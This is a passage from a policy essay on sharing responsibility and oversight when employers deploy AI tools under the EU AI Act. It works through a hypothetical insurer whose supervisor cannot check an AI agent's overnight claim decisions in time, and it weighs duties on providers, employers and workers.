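| Employer | Decide which tasks the tool may do, teach the checks for those tasks, allow time for them and pass on reports of faults | Missing or unworkable checks, and tasks it should not have delegated |
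| User | Make the checks she has the time and authority to make, and report faults | Checks she could have made but skipped |

A small firm would need a lighter version. The bakery owner's email about prices and allergens could cover most of the duties in the employer's row, if the tool's provider had met its own duties.

The greater risk is that everyone blames someone else. To prevent this, the law could let an injured customer claim the full loss from the employer, which could then recover a share from the provider. Unions had hoped for clearer rules on compensation for harm from AI, and in *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, ETUC condemned the Commission's 2025 decision to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. Without such a rule, a customer may have to work out which of two companies caused an error that neither will explain.

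### An agent whose work nobody can check in time

All of these positions assume that somebody can check the output. Suppose the imaginary German insurer gives an AI agent 40 claims to settle overnight, about a day's work for one clerk. The agent's supervisor has an hour each morning to check its decisions. If a full check takes ten minutes, she can check six claims. If two of the 40 decisions are wrong and she picks six at random, she has only a 28% chance of catching at least one error, even if she recognises every error she sees.

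Training cannot give her the missing 340 minutes. It could teach her to check the largest refusals first and to tell her manager that she cannot vouch for the rest. It would be more useful to train the manager who delegated 40 claims and allowed one hour. Article 4 covers both of them, but the insurer could train both well and still keep the same schedule.

A duty on the provider would help more. The agent could attach the relevant clause and invoice to every decision, stop before any irreversible step, and keep a log. If this cut a full check to three minutes, the supervisor could check 20 claims instead of six. But she would still leave half the claims unchecked, and she might trust the agent's tidy summary too much, since the model that made a mistake may also have written the justification for it.

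Awareness of automation bias is almost irrelevant when a supervisor approves 40 claims in an hour. She spends 90 seconds on each, and the lack of time is enough to explain what she misses. However, the time stamps that Laux and Ruschemeier want experts to examine would be excellent evidence against the insurer, because they would show that the schedule made proper oversight impossible.

Green's argument fits this case better than it fits ordinary office work. The supervisor's signature would reassure customers and regulators without protecting anyone. His remedy of improving the system or not using it may still be too strict, because the agent might make fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced. The insurer could check this before the agent affects anyone by running it on several hundred past claims with known correct outcomes, though the agent could still get new kinds of claim wrong.

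If a wrong refusal then ruined a customer's home, under Elish's analysis the supervisor would take the blame because her name was on the approval. The unions would place responsibility on those who designed and deployed the agent. This seems right, but the right they propose to overturn automated decisions would do little for her, since she doesn't know which decisions to overturn. Consulting staff before deploying the agent could help more, because they could say how long a proper check takes. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains.

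Under the combined rule, the insurer could delegate only work that somebody can check, or work whose errors it can afford and correct. Suppose ten of the 40 decisions are refusals. The supervisor could spend two minutes finding the clause behind each refusal and use the remaining 40 minutes to check four other claims in full. The agent could pay the other small claims without review. Some of those payments would be too high, but the insurer would bear that loss, having chosen to save on checking. Payments that are too low would still hurt customers, so customers would need a simple way to have a person review their claims.

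This arrangement works because the claims are separate. If the agent spent the night investigating one suspected fraud across 300 documents, an early misreading could distort everything that followed, yet a sample of its later steps might look consistent. The insurer would have to make the agent pause at intermediate stages or have a second investigator start from the original documents. Either would use up much of the time saved.

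The insurer would also need people who can still investigate a claim themselves. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that professionals such as caseworkers and lawyers need enough independent judgement to avoid approving AI output without scrutiny, and that AI literacy alone is insufficient. The insurer would therefore keep giving clerks some claims to handle from start to finish, even when the agent could settle them faster. The supervisor should sign only for the claims she has checked, so that the record shows which decisions no person reviewed.
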